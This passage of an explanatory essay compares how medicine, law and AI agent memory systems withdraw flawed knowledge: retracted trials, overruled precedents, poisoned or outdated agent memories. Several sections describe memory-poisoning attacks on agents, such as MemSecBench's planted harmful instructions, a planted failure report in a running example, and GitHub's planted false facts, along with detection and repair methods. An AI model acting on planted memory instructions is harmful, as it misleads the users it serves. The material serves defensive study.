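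Estimates of how many patients died because of the guideline are disputed. They multiply an uncertain increase in risk by a guess at how many patients took the drugs because of the advice.

In August 2013 the ESC and its American counterparts told doctors not to start beta-blockers routinely before surgery. A year later, Medical Xpress (2014) reported, a new ESC guideline stopped recommending them for low- and intermediate-risk operations. The 2022 edition recommends against starting them routinely, according to The Hospitalist. Withdrawing the advice to start beta-blockers does not mean that patients already taking them should stop. The American Heart Association's *2024 Guideline for Perioperative Cardiovascular Management slide set* (2024) advises those patients to continue through surgery, since stopping suddenly can be dangerous.

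The British researchers also proposed that every guideline name people who promise to retract it at once if its advice proves harmful. These people would be something like the owner that a playbook rule needs.

### Retracted trials in reviews and guidelines

Poldermans's dismissal was widely reported, so the guideline's users could hear about it, but most retractions get much less attention. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) followed 1,330 retracted trials and found that 312 had contributed data to 847 systematic reviews. About 38% of those reviews came out after a journal had retracted at least one of their trials.

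The researchers then recalculated 3,902 pooled results without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of them, and 16.0% gained or lost statistical significance. Results based on only a few trials were more likely to change.

In 68 of the reviews, at least one result changed enough to alter its likely conclusion, and 157 guideline documents cited those 68 reviews. The guidelines didn't necessarily give bad advice, because they may not have used the results that changed. For example, one review compared two drugs for nausea after surgery. Without the retracted trials, only three of its 19 trials on that question remained, and the apparent difference between the drugs disappeared. A guideline had cited the review but hadn't used that result.

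Tracing the damage is slow because references point only to earlier work. A reader can go from a guideline to its reviews and from a review to its trials, but a retracted trial doesn't come with a list of everything that used it. Xu and colleagues had to start from 82,398 citations to find the 847 reviews. Even after other researchers alerted the teams that wrote reviews using retracted trials, 89% of the reviews were still uncorrected a year later.

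### How courts withdraw a precedent

A precedent can outlive doubts about its facts. In the ginger beer case, nobody proved there was a snail in the bottle. The House of Lords decided what the law would be if the woman's story was true, and the parties settled before a trial. The rule survives because it rests on the judges' reasoning about what manufacturers owe their customers, not on whether there was a snail. The DECREASE results, by contrast, were the evidence for the advice.

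The same question applies to an agent's lessons. If the report of Ellery's failure was planted, the lesson "Ellery is unreliable" loses its support, but "Send a small test file before switching tools" is still good advice, even if the same report prompted it.

Courts have several ways to remove or limit a bad precedent. A higher court can *overrule* it, and some courts can overrule their own precedents, a power the House of Lords decided in 1966 that it had. A court without that power may be able to limit the precedent by distinguishing it. England's Court of Appeal can also disregard one of its own decisions if the earlier judges overlooked a statute or a precedent that bound them. Lawyers call such a decision *per incuriam*, Latin for "through lack of care". Judges keep this exception narrow so that courts can't call a precedent careless just because they dislike it. Bad reasoning or a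 poorly argued case isn't normally enough.

Overruling leaves open what to do about decisions made under the old rule. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that for more than 30 years courts had used the wrong test to decide whether someone who took part in a crime was also guilty of a murder committed by a companion. Courts had convicted people who only foresaw that the companion might kill, when the law should have required an intention to assist or encourage the crime. The ruling didn't automatically undo the old convictions. Anyone who had missed the deadline for an appeal had to show substantial injustice, so some people could remain convicted under a test the court had rejected. The problem is smaller when an agent withdraws a rule about payments, but somebody still has to decide whether to review the payments it made under that rule.

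Lawyers also need to know when a precedent has fallen. In the United States they rely on commercial citation services, which list the later cases that cite a decision and flag those that criticise, limit or overrule it. In 2018 the law librarian Paul Hellyer compared three of these services, using 357 citations that at least one of them had marked as negative. Shepard's and KeyCite, the two best known, each missed or mislabelled about a third of the citations, and BCite more than two thirds. The sample excluded any negative citations that all three had missed, and the services may have improved since.

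KeyCite also flags some decisions that rely on an overruled case, even though no court has criticised the decisions themselves. Medicine has no comparable warning for a guideline based on a review that relies on a retracted trial.

### Finding everything that came from a bad note

Suppose an agent learns that a report of an Ellery failure was planted. It may already have used the report to rank export tools, and used that ranking to write a script that calls Zanric. Deleting the report leaves the ranking and the script in place.

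*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested what six existing memory systems do when someone deletes or corrects a source, or when a tool changes. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use, and more than 90% of later actions still relied on invalid information.

Their own system first withdraws everything that came from the bad source. It then rebuilds what it can from the remaining sources and puts back only versions that pass a check. This design ensures that no invalid item stays in use, provided the system has a complete record of which items came from which. But much of the memory doesn't come back. After a deletion, the system restored 22.4% of the items it had considered rebuilding on one benchmark and 5.1% on another.

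Withdrawing everything may also be unnecessary. Suppose an agent concluded that tonight's export could go ahead because either the main server or the backup was running. If it later learns that the main server was down, the conclusion still holds as long as the backup was up. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (Chae, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of reasoning with a simulated supply-chain assistant. The assistant received 24 facts, six of them wrong, drew conclusions from them and later received corrections. Its answers were right 90.7% of the time when an outdated conclusion stayed in memory and 99.6% when the researchers removed it. But only about a quarter of the conclusions that traced back to a corrected fact needed repair.

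A fairly short record was enough to find the wrong conclusions. When a language model noted only the facts that supported each conclusion, its notes led to about half of the conclusions downstream of a corrected fact in the longest chains, but to at least 95% of the wrong ones. The same number of links chosen at random led to only about two thirds of the wrong ones. These savings depend on conclusions having more support than they need. On a second benchmark, where each answer was one step in a chain of lookups, nearly everything downstream needed repair.

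Keeping a conclusion just because one of its sources survives is unsafe. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair method that would keep a travel plan with a fixed destination and budget even if the surviving source supported only the destination. Chae and colleagues point out that such a check misses conclusions that needed all their sources.

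### Repairs that don't last

Wang and colleagues tested their method on 150 cases in which a shopping, travel or customer-support agent had given a wrong answer because of a faulty memory. The method removes the faulty memory and reruns only the steps that could have affected the answer. The researchers then asked the last question again in a fresh session to see whether the repair had lasted. The "Fixed and stayed fixed" column combines their two figures into the share of all cases that stayed fixed.

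| Method | Fixed at first | Failed again, among those fixed | Fixed and stayed fixed | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.0 |
| Rerun only the affected steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.7 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.8 |
| Rerun nearly every step | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.0 |

Rerunning only the affected steps fixed the most answers at first, but more answers stayed correct when a language model planned the repair. The first method did worst with old information that the agent should already have deleted or updated, where 78.1% of the repaired failures came back. A developer who checked only the corrected answer would choose the method whose repairs were less likely to last.

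The researchers told each method which memories were faulty, but in practice somebody would have to work that out. *MemAudit* (2026) tries to do so by ranking suspicious memories after a failure, and reports that removing them made attacks much less successful in its own tests. But when Wang and colleagues adapted the approach to their benchmark, it removed only 31% of the faulty memories, even though it could use the benchmark's answer checker.

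Repairing the memory also doesn't bring back money that the agent has sent. *MemTX* (2026) reverses an action if the tool allows it, and otherwise records that it can't undo the action. It can't repair a note if nobody recorded where the note came from. Developers have little help checking whether such records are complete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the benchmarks in this area and found none that tests the whole chain from source to action.

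### Losing good lessons with the bad

An agent that deletes too much can also appear to have repaired its memory. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful instructions in the memories of 24 agent setups, using 310 cases about office work, coding and daily life. It then gave every agent the same request to clean up, without saying what to remove.

The agents removed or neutralised the planted memory in 86.3% of the cases where it had taken hold. They kept all the sound memories they needed in only 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. In roughly three cases in ten, an agent dealt with the planted memory but lost a sound memory it needed, and a test that checked only for the planted memory would have counted those cases as successes.

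Results ranged from 21% to 93% across setups. The best setup used GPT-5.5 with the A-MEM memory system in the OpenClaw framework. The same model and memory system reached only 24% in another framework, Hermes. Developers therefore can't rely on a good result for a memory product unless the test used the framework they use. Each setup attempted each case only once, and a language model did most of the scoring, agreeing with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

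Restoring an old copy of the playbook is simpler than repairing it selectively. But if a planted note has been there for a month, the copy from before it arrived also lacks a month of good lessons. The agent would have to review those lessons and decide which to add back. Some systems test a change and undo it if performance drops, but *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) notes that this catches damage only on the tasks chosen for the test.

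### End dates and checks before use

Some rules should expire even if nobody finds a mistake in them. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a supplier's document gives a payment procedure that is valid only until 30 June. An agent saves the account details but not the date, and on 13 July it pays an invoice into the old account. Storing the end date in a separate field would let ordinary software remove the instruction on time.

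Most lessons have no known end date, so a system has to check them or set a time limit. GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, does both. It saves each fact about a software project with references to the lines of code that support it (GitHub, 2026). Copilot is supposed to check those lines before using the fact, and its instructions encourage it to save a corrected version if the code contradicts what it saved. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot also deletes facts that go unused for 28 days, and the 28 days may restart when it checks and uses a fact. The feature has been on by default for individual paying subscribers since March 2026.

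GitHub tested the checks by planting false facts that contradicted the code and cited irrelevant or nonexistent lines. It reports that the agents consistently noticed and corrected them, but it doesn't give the number of cases, and the planted facts were fairly easy to catch. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) goes too far in promising that "stale or inaccurate context is never used", because the check is an instruction to a language model, which may not follow it. The check also can't show whether a lesson follows from its source. If the agent checked "Use Zanric first" against the log of the night Ellery failed, it would find a real failure and might keep the rule.

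A better check for that lesson would use all the recent runs. The playbook could store the comparison instead of its result, so that ordinary software recalculates both tools' success rates before each export. The advice would then change as those rates changed, and one bad night would have little effect on it.

Checking before use also seems to help ordinary work, or at least not to hinder it. In GitHub's trial, developers accepted 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it didn't. The trial didn't test memory without the checks, so we can't tell how much the checks contributed. *Always-On Agents* found, however, that most collections of agent skills don't retest a stored procedure before running it.

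Deleting rules that go unused can remove ones that are still correct. "Make a backup before deleting a database" may not come up for months, and going unused for 28 days doesn't show that it is wrong. The 28-day limit makes more sense for details of a codebase, which change often and are easy to look up again. A regular review by the rule's owner would be safer for a rule about a rare danger.

A lesson may also need review because the verifier behind it was faulty. Suppose the export verifier counted any file as a success, even an empty one. Once somebody fixes it, every lesson that relied on the old results is in doubt. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a proposal to link each stored conclusion to the evaluator that produced it, so that the conclusion expires when the evaluator changes.

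### Keeping a rule withdrawn

Some systems retire skills that perform badly. The robots in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) mark a skill as verified if it succeeds at least 50% of the time over three or more uses, and as deprecated if it succeeds at most 20% of the time over ten or more. Like a tally of helpful marks, these thresholds don't measure how well the alternative would have done, so "Use Zanric first" would probably become a verified rule.

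An agent may also write a bad lesson again after someone deletes it, particularly if the failure that prompted it is still in the log. *Selm* (2026) describes a skill library that moves retired skills to a "graveyard" and blocks any new skill with the same name, which stops a bad skill from being repeatedly removed and added back. An agent could presumably still bring the skill back under another name.

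The opposite mistake is to block something that should be tested again. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports that wrongly filed entries in one system's memory later prevented it from proposing the models they described. The list of retired lessons should therefore include why each was retired and what would reverse that decision. If the agent dropped Ellery because its operator had closed the server, a notice that the server is running again should justify a new test.
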